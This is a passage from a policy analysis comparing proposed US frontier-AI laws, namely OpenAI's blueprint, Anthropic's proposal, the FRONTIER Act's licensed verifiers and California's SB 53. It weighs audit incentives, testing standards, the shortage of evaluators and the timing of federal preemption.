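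The harm from a wrong score depends on what the government can do with the result, and two leading developers disagree about what it should be able to do. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would make CAISI test models before release. In a review of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. If a safe model failed by mistake, its developer would suffer some embarrassment under OpenAI's plan but could still release it, while under Anthropic's plan the government could keep it off the market.

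Khan also warns that an agency free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know the most. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would help but would also slow the updates that make this design attractive.

### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act would leave the choice of tests to private organizations. A very large developer would hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety framework and practices are adequate. To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan naming its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate.

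The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

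None of this would apply to Heron, because it falls below the compute line. Even the Secretary's emergency power covers only frontier models.

A verifier that wrongly approved a dangerous model could lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

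King expects competition to reward good verifiers, and Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, likes the combination of one public standard and competing methods. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this can lead to "rubber stamping", as it did in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It suggests investigating whether insurers or a regulator-run fund could pay instead, though there is little evidence on these alternatives. The bill has some protections, including conflict-of-interest rules and the Under Secretary's power to order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings.

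Outside evaluators are also in short supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier models. It also describes four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company being audited. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level.

King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is more critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objects that developers would still decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justify its release.

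### Should the law or the measurement come first?

Most of these designs need tests that experts have not agreed on. Khan mainly objects that OpenAI's blueprint relies on measurements and definitions that don't exist. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. CAISI would develop the missing methods later, together with the companies it was measuring. Khan compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which after four years has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

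A company that helps write a test could steer it towards tasks that its own models do badly, or towards methods that only large companies can afford. Experts also move between policy work and AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, now works at Anthropic.

Cuéllar also contributed to *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53. The report gives the main reply to Khan's objection. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early laws may lock in bad policies, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. The report argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can build on. Companies have to disclose how they assess and manage risks, and public bodies can check those disclosures.

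The reply is persuasive for duties to test and report, but SB 53 is unlikely to produce a capability threshold by itself. Each developer chooses its own tests, so five developers could publish hacking scores that no regulator could compare. To get usable measurements, a law would have to require every developer to use the same tasks, token budget and number of attempts, and to publish the scores even when no duty depends on them yet.

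Khan accepts some early legislation, and considers disclosure the part of OpenAI's blueprint that Congress could put into force most quickly. Khan is more worried that Congress will cancel state laws before the federal replacement works. ARI makes the same complaint about the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules immediately. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier got its licence, very large developers would have up to another year to begin assessments. The first assessments might therefore not begin until at least 18 months after the law passed. Congress could close that gap by keeping the state rules in force until then.
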